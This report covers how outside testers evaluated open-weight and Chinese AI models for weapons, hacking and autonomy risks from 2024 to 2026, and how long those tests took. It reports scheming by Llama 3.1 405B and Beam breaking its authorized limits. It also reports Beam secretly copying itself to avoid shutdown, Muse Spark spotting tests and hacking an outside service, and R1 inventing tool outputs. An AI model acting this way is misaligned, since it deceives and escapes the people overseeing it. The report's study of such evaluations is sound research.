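# Outside Testing of Open-Weight and Non-Western AI Models for Catastrophic Risks, 2024 to 2026: Coverage and Delay

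## What counts as a serious outside test, and how delay is measured

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through an app or programming interface that the developer controls. Some of the strongest open-weight models of 2024 to 2026 came from companies with few links to the governments, institutes and nonprofits that test AI for catastrophic risks. These risks are chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, help with hacking, and the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision. The testers mostly had to wait for the models' public release. How many of the releases they then tested seriously, in which risk areas, and after how many weeks depends heavily on what counts as a test and which two dates are used to measure the delay.

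Delay matters more with open weights than with closed ones. If a test of a closed model finds something alarming, the developer can tighten its filters, ban users or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently removes those options, because anyone can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on and run them unmonitored on private machines. A test that appears three months later cannot stop the release, but it can still inform defenders. UK AISI treats the months between a closed model and the open-weight model that matches it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the closed model can repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Only a test of the open-weight model shows whether that time has run out. Defenders also have reason to want the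 measurement because they use these models themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the economics of open-weight release, recounts that Hugging Face, the platform where many developers post their weights, turned to a self-hosted copy of a Chinese model after commercial models refused to analyze material from a live attack.

### The developers and the testers

A developer is weakly tied if it has no standing arrangement that gives outside safety evaluators access to its models before release. In China, this group includes DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became known worldwide for its R1 model in January 2025. It also includes Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which develops the large Qwen family. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), also in Beijing, makes the GLM series. MiniMax, in Shanghai,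 has open-weight models too. Outside China, the best-known developers in the group are Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, and the French company Mistral. Smaller developers sometimes join the group.

By contrast, AISI says that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have worked with it on testing their most advanced models. In the United States, the government's testing center announced agreements on pre-deployment evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Meta is harder to classify because the British newspaper Eastern Eye reported in August 2026 that UK AISI tests models from Meta, among others, before wider deployment. If that arrangement is ongoing, Meta is no longer weakly tied for the models it covers,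 even if it was for the earlier Llama releases.

Companies without such arrangements also tend to publish less about the dangers they plan for. Some developers issue frontier safety policies, which set out which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the twelve developers that had issued one by April 2026. The twelve include Meta but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax or Mistral.

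Three organizations do most of the relevant testing. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recently took the name in the title of its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it published its main tests of open-weight models under the old one. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and also evaluates what its mandate calls "adversary" systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence. It deals with Chinese companies mainly through these evaluations, so the lack of an early-access agreement is weak evidence about how careful a Chinese company is. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

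That counterpart is the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests publicly available models as well as those it can access before release. METR, a US nonprofit, measures how well models work autonomously. It publishes results for open-weight and closed models on one page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases.

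### How testers measure the three risk areas

A hazardous-capability test measures what a model can do in biological or chemical weapons work, offensive hacking, or autonomous action. The cheapest method is a set of questions. WMDP, a widely used set, covers knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber misuse. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, on practical laboratory know-how. Such sets are easy to repeat on a new model, but as Zhang notes, they poorly imitate the back-and-forth of a real misuse attempt. They also become less informative as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded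 it by up to 60%. Once models score above that baseline, gains of a few percentage points are little evidence of whether a person using the model could get an experiment to work.

Trials with people address that directly. Researchers give one group access to a model, restrict another to ordinary tools such as web search, and compare their performance. Safety researchers call the difference uplift, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as its main label because it presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Results so far vary. Among the studies compiled in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a 2024 exercise with 15 small teams found no significant advantage for those with a language model as well as the web (p = 0.64). A 2025 laboratory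 pilot favored the group with AI, but with five people in each group it was too small to be conclusive. In a 2026 study of 57 novices working at a computer rather than a lab bench, access to models made answers about four times as accurate.

These trials measure different things, which explains some of the variation in their results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends first stating explicitly how harm would occur, then using that to choose which outcome to measure. There is no official standard yet. On November 24, 2026, NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until the following February. Expert red-teaming falls between question sets and trials. Specialists play the adversary and probe the model by hand, and the results depend a good deal on who the specialists are.

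Testers measure hacking ability mostly with agent tasks, in which the model is given tools and a goal. UK AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow cyber tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or exploiting a website. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task.

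A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The score is the number of steps completed, averaged over ten runs. A range comes closer to a real intrusion than separate tasks do, but UK AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls halfway. It may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long task.

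METR's standard measure of autonomy is the time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR has skilled people complete most of its tasks, over a hundred in all and chiefly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* the time horizon, the curve has the form

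P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The time horizon is a measure of difficulty, and people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

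All of these numbers depend on elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows its full ability. METR first tries each new model on a small practice set, chooses the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. For an open-weight model, it must also find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since the tasks are private. This takes at least one to two weeks. Poor elicitation biases results downward, and haste makes the problem worse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) links short evaluation windows to shallow tests and low confidence. UK AISI says that it made no special effort to optimize the open-weight models in its cyber comparison and so probably underestimated them slightly. A determined user can also retrain an open-weight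 model for a harmful purpose, and few outside testers try such retraining.

### What makes a test serious

A serious test is a published outside test of hazardous capabilities that uses tasks hard enough to separate models and compares the result with other models. The comparison is needed to judge marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If a new model only repeats what cheaper and older ones offer, its release changes little, even if its score looks alarming on its own. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still fail to make such comparisons systematically. The tasks also need to be of suitable difficulty, because a test can't distinguish between models if they all score near zero or near the top. Even good tests become too easy as models improve, and METR warns that any time horizon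 above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

Four invented cases show where the line falls.

If a university group sends a new model 500 harmful requests and reports that it refuses 60% of them, that is a safeguard test and does not count as a serious outside test. It measures how often the model refuses, not how useful its help would be. The refusal rate is an especially poor guide to the risk from open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away.

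A nonprofit tests the model on graduate-level science and mathematics questions and ranks it against six others. The tester is independent, the tasks are hard and the model is compared with others, but this does not count either, because a general knowledge benchmark does not measure hazardous ability. A high score might be a reason to run a biology test, but it cannot replace one.

A security institute gives the model 40 hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, and publishes the results beside those of three closed models and two older open-weight ones. This counts as a serious outside test, but only of hacking. UK AISI likewise says that no inferences about other capabilities can be drawn from its own comparison.

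If a government agency tests a model and shows the results only to ministers, the test does not count until the agency publishes the results, and then it counts from the day of publication. This holds even if the test covers all three areas and is better than any of these. Such a test leaves ministers better informed, but nobody outside can check it, and most of the people who have to defend networks never learn of it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes that UK AISI tested open-weight models internally during 2025 and later gave only a summary range, with no breakdown by model. On June 10, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an order to CAISI, the US center, to stop publishing capability reports. CAISI did publish an assessment of a model that Z.ai released six days later, but by November ABC News reported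 that the center had stopped publishing its research. A gap in the public record after mid-2026 is therefore weaker evidence that nobody tested a model than an earlier gap would be.

An outside test is one run and reported by a body that neither built the model nor answers to its developer, so results that appear only in the developer's own documents do not qualify. Tests by competitors count, but the reader should know who ran them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, and ran DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking for comparison. Its measurements of those three models are outside tests under this definition. However, OpenAI had an interest in showing that its own release would add little to what was already available, and it retrained gpt-oss to bring out harmful abilities while leaving the other models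 as they were.

Others could reasonably define a serious test differently, since the field has no agreed standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge." This report's standard is low. It requires neither a trial with people nor a minimum amount of elicitation, and a model can pass a serious test and still be dangerous. The machine-learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

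### Counting the weeks

Lag is the number of weeks from a model's release to the first publication of a serious test:

lag = (publication date − release date) / 7

with the difference in days. Writers on open-weight models also use the word for how far a model trails the best closed ones, as when UK AISI puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. That is a fact about the models. Lag in the sense used here is a fact about the testers, and a model could be level with the frontier and wait a year for a test.

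Both dates in the formula are open to choice. Many developers offer a model through an app or interface first and publish the weights later, so "release" can mean first access or weight release. The delay can also be measured to the date of testing instead of the date of publication. For example, a hypothetical model might become available to use on March 2 and to download on March 30. An institute might then finish testing it on April 13 and publish the results on May 4.

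| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First access, March 2 | Publication, May 4 | 9 weeks |
| First access, March 2 | End of testing, April 13 | 6 weeks |
| Weight release, March 30 | Publication, May 4 | 5 weeks |
| Weight release, March 30 | End of testing, April 13 | 2 weeks |

First access is the only starting date that every model has, including non-Western flagships whose weights are never released, and any outsider can begin work that day. There is also a good case for starting at weight release, because the release becomes irreversible then and some testers wait for it. UK AISI, for example, announced that it would test Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same basis as its other open-weight models once the weights were out. Measured from weight release, the lag is negative if a test comes out while the weights are still private. Those cases are interesting because the developer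 could in principle still decide not to release the weights, and reporting only one delay figure would hide them.

The rest of this report measures delay from first access to first publication, and gives the other dates where they differ. Ending the count at the date of testing would be fairer to testers, who may spend weeks on checking and clearance. METR says the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be significant. But testing dates are often vague or missing. NIST, for instance, says only that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Results also don't help most defenders until they are public.

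The lag before the first serious test has to be measured separately for each risk area. Suppose that a biology test of the invented model appears on August 31 and that nobody ever tests its autonomy. Its lag is 9 weeks if any serious test counts, 26 weeks for biology, and undefined for autonomy. The overall figure understates the delay in other areas, since hacking tests are the easiest to automate and one of them is enough to set the figure. Any average also leaves out models that nobody tested, so testers who examined two models quickly and ignored the other twenty would have an excellent average lag. Lag therefore has to be reported with coverage, the share of releases on a fixed list that received a serious test, counted overall and by risk area.

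### Which releases belong on the list

A coverage rate is meaningful only if its denominator is well chosen. Chinese developers alone released a great many models between 2024 and 2026, many of them small versions or specialized variants that no one would expect a government institute to examine. Counting all of them would push coverage close to zero. Counting only famous models would overstate coverage, because a model can become famous by being tested.

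A release belongs on the list if it was its developer's flagship and if, when it came out, it led or nearly led either open-weight models or non-Western models. Later fame or disappointment does not change whether it is included. "Nearly led" leaves room for judgment, and a reader who defines it more strictly will get a somewhat different share. UK AISI used a similar standard for its public comparison, choosing two models because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in hacking ability at release. Because testers choose models by much the same standard as the list does, coverage on the list will be higher than coverage of everything these companies released.

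## Open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and other developers outside China

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024. It came closer to the best closed models than earlier open-weight models had. People could use it and download it on the same day, so the delay before testing is the same whether it is measured from first use or from the release of the weights. At least five sets of tests covered the model, and a sixth almost certainly did. The first serious outside test came a few weeks, a few months or about a year after release, depending on which tests count as serious. Newer models overtook it long ago, and the tests are now mainly of historical interest.

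### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published its own hacking tests on the day of release. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) assessed eight security risks in the Llama 3 models and in leading models from other developers. It added tests of automated social engineering, help for a human attacker, and attacks that a model carries out alone. These tests measure dangerous abilities and include a comparison, so they might well have counted as serious if someone other than Meta had run them.

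The first serious outside test was probably *Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 hacking tasks that researchers at Stanford University took from four professional-level competitions. In these competitions, known as capture the flag, entrants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. Many of the tasks were too hard for the models of the time, so the researchers also split them into intermediate steps to record partial progress. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed, did best, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

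The exact lag is uncertain. *Cybench* first came out in August 2024, less than six weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. But the researchers later added at least one model, because the revised text includes o1-preview, which OpenAI released on September 12. If they added the Llama model in the same revision, the lag was more than seven weeks.

American, British and Singaporean government institutes tested the model in a joint exercise in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* described the exercise for a meeting in San Francisco on November 20, 17 weeks after the model's release. The institutes used three public benchmarks, which covered grade-school arithmetic, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages, and did not measure hazards. The network acknowledged that the first two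 benchmarks were probably too easy to be informative. The exercise included no other model for comparison.

The exercise was meant to compare methods, but its lessons also apply to hazard tests. On the arithmetic questions, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the three teams found that they were extracting answers differently and allowing the model different amounts of text to reason in. On reading comprehension, the American team put more work into its prompts and got a score of 82.7, while the British team got 73.3 with the same model. A hacking or biology test run with basic prompts could understate a model's ability by as much. The network's second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), was also about methods. Only the third, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, included cybersecurity threats.

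Apollo Research, a British organization that studies deception by AI models, published tests of scheming in early December 2024, about 19 weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Its researchers gave each model a goal and placed it in situations where deceiving or evading its overseers would help achieve it. Llama 3.1 405B was one of five models that schemed in at least some of these situations. These tests are the closest to an outside test of autonomous action by the full-sized model, since Fudan University's self-replication tests that month used a smaller Llama. They fit the definition of a serious test only loosely, because they measure what a model is disposed to do as much as what it can do. They also do not show how long or difficult a task the model could complete unsupervised.

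Outside testing for biological risks took much longer. In the RAND working paper *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA that anyone can order commercially, and found that all three could accurately guide a user through the process. The paper appeared on June 12, 2025, 46 weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B and about two months after Llama 4 had replaced it. RAND published its own edition, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), on December 31, 75 weeks after the model's release.

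Brent and McKelvey were challenging a reassuring view that was common at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, had concluded that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning a biological attack, compared with access to the internet. Many safety assessments assumed that the main obstacle for attackers is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain in the lab and cannot easily put into words. Brent and McKelvey argue that text can convey most of what a builder needs. They reply that people without formal training have carried out complex technical work, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who synthesized explosives in 2011. The review argues that information is only one of the things an attacker needs, since nobody can cause harm until they have physically made, tested and released something.

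Conversations with a model can't settle this, because they show that it can give the instructions, but not how much a search engine would have supplied or whether a novice could follow them. The test also doesn't distinguish between the three models, since all of them succeeded, and by a strict reading of the definition it is not a serious test. The next candidate is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), which tested troubleshooting of laboratory protocols and hazardous biological and chemical knowledge. The models tested included Llama and had up to 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest.

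| Test | Weeks after release | What it measured | Serious outside test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 0 | Hacking | No, Meta ran it |
| *Cybench* | Under 6, or over 7 | Hacking | Yes |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 17 | Arithmetic, reading, languages | No, it measured no hazard |
| Apollo Research | About 19 | Scheming | Doubtful |
| Brent and McKelvey | 46 | Guidance on recovering a virus | Doubtful, all three models succeeded |
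| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | 49 to 53 | Biology and chemistry | Yes, if the largest model was Llama 3.1 405B |

The lag before the first serious test of any kind was a matter of weeks, but it was 46 to 53 weeks for biology and either 19 weeks or undefined for autonomous action. The shortest figure comes from a university rather than from any of the government institutes set up for such testing. Those institutes had the model within four months, but they used it to practice working together.

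### Llama 4, Mistral and the Gulf developers

Outside hazard tests have mostly covered Mistral's models as part of larger comparisons. *Cybench* included Mixtral 8x22b, which Mistral had released in April 2024, about four months before the first version of the study. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also included at least one Mistral model. Neither study focused on Mistral, and a developer whose models are tested only this way depends on researchers choosing to include them. Academic comparisons do have an advantage over a dedicated study, because they report each model's score alongside those of its rivals.

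Nobody has established whether Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, or Mistral's later flagships received a serious outside test. The same is true of the Gulf's best-known open-weight models, Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and K2 Think from the city's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Until someone has searched properly, these models should be left out of any coverage rate rather than counted as untested. Security companies often publish jailbreak results soon after a release, but those are safeguard tests and would not count as serious outside tests here.

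### Meta's open models of 2026

After Llama 4, Meta published no open weights for 16 months. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a high-end home computer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model scores 35 on the firm's general intelligence index, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta gave Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, access before the release, but to measure general ability rather than hazards.

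Meta assessed Glimmer's hazards itself. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, reports six biology and chemistry tests and compares Glimmer with two models of similar size and the much larger Kimi K3. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six, including a test of practical laboratory work with human pathogens, where it scored 52.3% and Kimi K3 scored 59.6%. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable materially new threats. It did not test Glimmer for hacking or loss of control, but rated those risks "moderate or lower" because the stronger closed model Muse Spark 1.0 had received that rating. The inference is reasonable because Meta distilled Glimmer from the Muse Spark line, but it means that Glimmer's rating depends on the quality of the earlier tests.

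Reflection AI, a competing American developer, tested Muse Glimmer as one of twelve comparison models for its own Beam and published the results in November 2026, 12 to 16 weeks after Glimmer's release. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each model three times on every biology test, at its highest reasoning effort and with its developer's recommended settings. All thirteen models, including Beam, scored at least 48.3% on the human-pathogen test. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the questions, says that a score of 31% exceeds the median for experts answering in their own fields. Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk biology requests, more than any other model, though that figure measures only its safeguards.

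Reflection had an interest in the outcome, because its case for releasing Beam depends on showing that other open-weight models are already as capable. However, Meta tested Kimi K3 separately and got similar scores. On the human-pathogen test, Meta got 59.6% and Reflection got 60%. On a test of general molecular biology, Meta got 58.9% and Reflection got 59.3%. Scores on multiple-choice tests like these seem to vary little between testers, which is less likely to be true of agent tasks. Reflection's comparison also covered three other models from outside China: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Inkling 1T, which came second on a test of practical virology with 55.5%.

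The comparison did not include Muse Spark Open, which matters more. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights on October 15. Meta built the 816-billion-parameter model to code and carry out long tasks, the abilities most relevant to hacking and autonomy. Meta says it gave the model extra safety training, evaluated it for the most severe risks, and found that it met the thresholds for release. The announcement mentions no outside tester, and Meta promises a full evaluation report "soon."

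A news search on December 6, 2026 found no outside hazard test of Muse Spark Open. This is not yet remarkable, because the weights had been out for only seven weeks, and a news search could miss a technical paper. But PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows that the model is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Artificial Analysis was already describing as Meta's closed flagship on August 10. At least 16 weeks had therefore passed since outsiders first had access to the model. They had nine weeks or more to test the closed version and publish results while Meta could still decide against releasing the weights.

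UK AISI may have unpublished results on Meta's models if it examines them before deployment, as Eastern Eye reported in August. Meta has also used an outside tester, Apollo Research, for its closed model Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed, meaning that Muse Spark often recognized that it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. If later versions share the trait, outside results on the open model's tendency to cause harm will be hard to interpret, though anyone with the weights can at least look for the trait directly.

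### Beam and tests that the developer arranges

Reflection hired outside companies to test Beam, its first open-weight model, before publishing the weights in November 2026. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, and its technical report compares it with leading Chinese and American models.

Irregular, a company that sells security evaluations to AI developers, ran the most relevant of these tests. It gave Beam private challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking networks and avoiding detection. Beam's average success rate ranged from 43% to 60% by category. It completed none of the longer scenarios, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole operation. Irregular concluded that Beam, in the form tested, could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks but did not materially change the threat.

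Reflection also ran 50 of Irregular's challenges itself, this time with other open-weight models for comparison. Each model had up to 1,000 commands per challenge. The best two solved 31 of the 50, and the rest solved between 6 and 30. Beam solved only 9 of the 14 easy challenges, when most models solved nearly all of them, yet it had the second-highest score on the hard ones. The software that connected Beam to its tools, which Reflection had not tuned for hacking, is a likelier cause of the easy failures than lack of skill, because a model that can do difficult exploits should be able to do easy ones. Reflection concedes that better software could raise the score materially, so the results may understate what a determined user could do with Beam.

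Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI models, mainly tested the safeguards. Its automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario to obtain harmful help, across 50 scenarios each for biology and chemistry and 100 for hacking. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area, but at least one succeeded in most of the hacking scenarios and in fewer than half of those in biology and chemistry. Because the grading rewards operational detail, a success shows that Beam could provide specific help, but a failure could mean either that the model refused or that it lacked the information. Most of the 1,500 hours of manual probing that Reflection bought from two other companies, Handshake and Mercor, also tested safeguards.

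Gray Swan also tested whether Beam would break rules to finish a task. In a hacking exercise that Beam could solve within its authorized limits, it stayed within them in all five runs. When the only solution lay outside those limits, it exceeded them in four of five runs. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, but the difference suggests that Beam kept to the limits mainly when it could finish the task within them. No outsider had finished testing Beam's autonomy by release. Andon Labs, which specializes in such trials, was still observing it run a vending business in Reflection's New York office.

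One advantage of this arrangement is that the results came out with the model, rather than weeks or months later as with Llama 3.1 405B. More importantly, Reflection was able to use failures from the early rounds of manual probing in later training.

Testing before release involves a trade-off in access. Irregular and Gray Swan could examine Beam before anyone else, and the manual testers could probe intermediate versions that the public never saw. But early testers often cannot retrain the model, as testers who wait for the weights can, and none of the outside tests in the report involved retraining. Irregular's qualification that its verdict applies to the "tested form" is therefore important.

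The main drawback is limited independence, since Reflection chose the testers, commissioned the work and wrote the account of it. Irregular's evaluation gets two paragraphs, with no number of tasks or attempts and no scores for other models. Reflection also used Gray Swan's attack data to train Beam, so Beam may have become better at resisting Gray Swan's style of attack than at resisting attacks in general. Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent. For example, it gives 50 scenarios each for biology and chemistry, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150 for each. Gray Swan may have drawn the scenarios from a larger pool, but readers can't tell.

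Reflection's own tests are the clearest example of how much the choice of author matters. In one set of simulated scenarios, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish the work, and it did not disclose this. It usually acknowledged beforehand that the copying was not allowed. Reflection calls the rates in these tests low, and the figure for this category is 0.3. But all of the violations came from one of three scenarios, so Beam probably did this in most runs of that scenario. Reflection's explanation, that Beam copied itself to finish the task and not to preserve itself, may be correct, but an independent author would probably have given the finding more prominence.

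The pre-release tests do not meet the definition of a serious outside test because the results appear only in the developer's document, and Irregular's come without a comparison to other models. That is a harsh outcome for a company that did more before release than most open-weight developers. Irregular could easily change it by publishing its own report with the scores of two or three other models beside Beam's.

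Even then, Reflection would decide whether to release Beam by comparing it with other open-weight models, a standard that becomes more permissive over time. It rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four categories it considered, which means no material increase over comparable open-weight models. In biology, part of the evidence was a trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 scored zero and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Nobody worked without an AI model, so the trial could not measure how much either model helps beyond a web search. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither gives novices material help. This kind of rule lets each developer match the risk of models already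 available, so its safety depends on someone having properly tested those models, most of which are Chinese.

Relying on a few commercial testers also has risks. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing, and that three AI labs had breaches within two weeks through the same testing vendor. The vendor had left its test environments online with safeguards switched off.

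## DeepSeek and Qwen models, late 2024 to September 2025

DeepSeek released V3, a general chat model, on December 26, 2024, and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on January 20, 2025. Anyone could download both. The company's free app quickly topped the app store rankings, and people used it more than 800 million times in March, according to IFP, an American policy institute. By early March, METR had measured how well both models worked autonomously. The US government did not publish a measurement of R1's hacking ability until September 30. By then, neither METR nor any American or British government institute had published a test of how much R1 could help with biological or chemical weapons.

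METR and CAISI did most of the published outside testing of DeepSeek's models in this period, and METR also tested two older Qwen models from Alibaba.

| Model | Release | Weeks to METR's first report | Weeks to CAISI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 7, 2024 | 55.0 | Not covered |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 19, 2024 | 40.1 | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | 6.9 | Not covered |
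| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 6.3 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 24, 2025 | 13.6 | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | 4.3 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | Not covered | 5.7 |

The date for V3.1 is when DeepSeek announced the model. The lag can't be much shorter than the table shows, because CAISI's report includes usage figures for the model's first four weeks (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

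DeepSeek and Alibaba took no part in METR's tests. METR's *Evaluation reports* page labels all three of the nonprofit's reports on Chinese models "No company involvement" and its reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models "Partnership." Partnership sometimes made METR much faster. It reported on OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 on the days they came out. But even in partnership, it took 12.3 weeks to report on GPT-4o and 18.9 weeks on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its six or seven weeks for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were not unusually slow. With DeepSeek, however, METR had no chance to publish before the weights were out.

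### METR's first two reports

*DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, published by the nonprofit METR on February 12, 2025, reports how V3 did on tasks that take people between five minutes and eight hours. Many of the 83 tasks involve hacking, AI research or the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running on its own. METR made all of them easier than the equivalent real-world work, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous.

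V3's time horizon was about 30 minutes, similar to that of the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shorter than those of o1 and the improved Sonnet of October 2024. METR also gave V3 six machine-learning research problems on which experts had spent eight hours each. In the same amount of time, V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. METR concluded that open-weight models, previously much further behind, were now about six months behind the best closed models on its tasks.

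The result depended heavily on elicitation. METR normally starts with a simple program that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the output. This works for most leading models, but V3 got stuck repeating the same action. METR switched to a more elaborate program called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan and proposes six commands, three based on the plan and three without it. The model then rates every command twice, and the program runs the one with the highest average rating. V3 did significantly better this way, which suggests that a tester with less time would have reported weaker capabilities.

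It is unclear whether more work would have raised the score again, and METR's report is inconsistent about this. In the opening summary, METR speculates that much more elicitation, including further training of the model for agent work, would not change the results significantly. Later in the report, it speculates that basic training of this kind could significantly increase V3's abilities. METR did not try such training, but users can, because V3's weights are open.

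METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* followed on March 5. METR used 76 tasks, most from the earlier set, and spent just under a week on elicitation. R1's time horizon was slightly over 35 minutes, compared with slightly under 33 for V3 on the same tasks. R1 was a little better than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released the previous September. On the research problems, R1 was only marginally better than V3. METR found no strong evidence that R1 could carry out cyberattacks, replicate itself or do other autonomous work better than a human expert could with more than half an hour.

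METR had expected a larger improvement, because in DeepSeek's own results R1 scored 30 percentage points higher than V3 on one programming test and 38 points higher on another. R1's poor use of tools may be part of the explanation. It sometimes called a tool incorrectly or made up the output of a tool it had not called, and it was bad at recovering from its own mistakes. Training could fix these faults without making the model more intelligent, so R1's weak result was less reassuring about its successors than about R1 itself. The result also shows why high scores on public programming benchmarks can't replace a test of autonomy.

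### The June 2025 comparison

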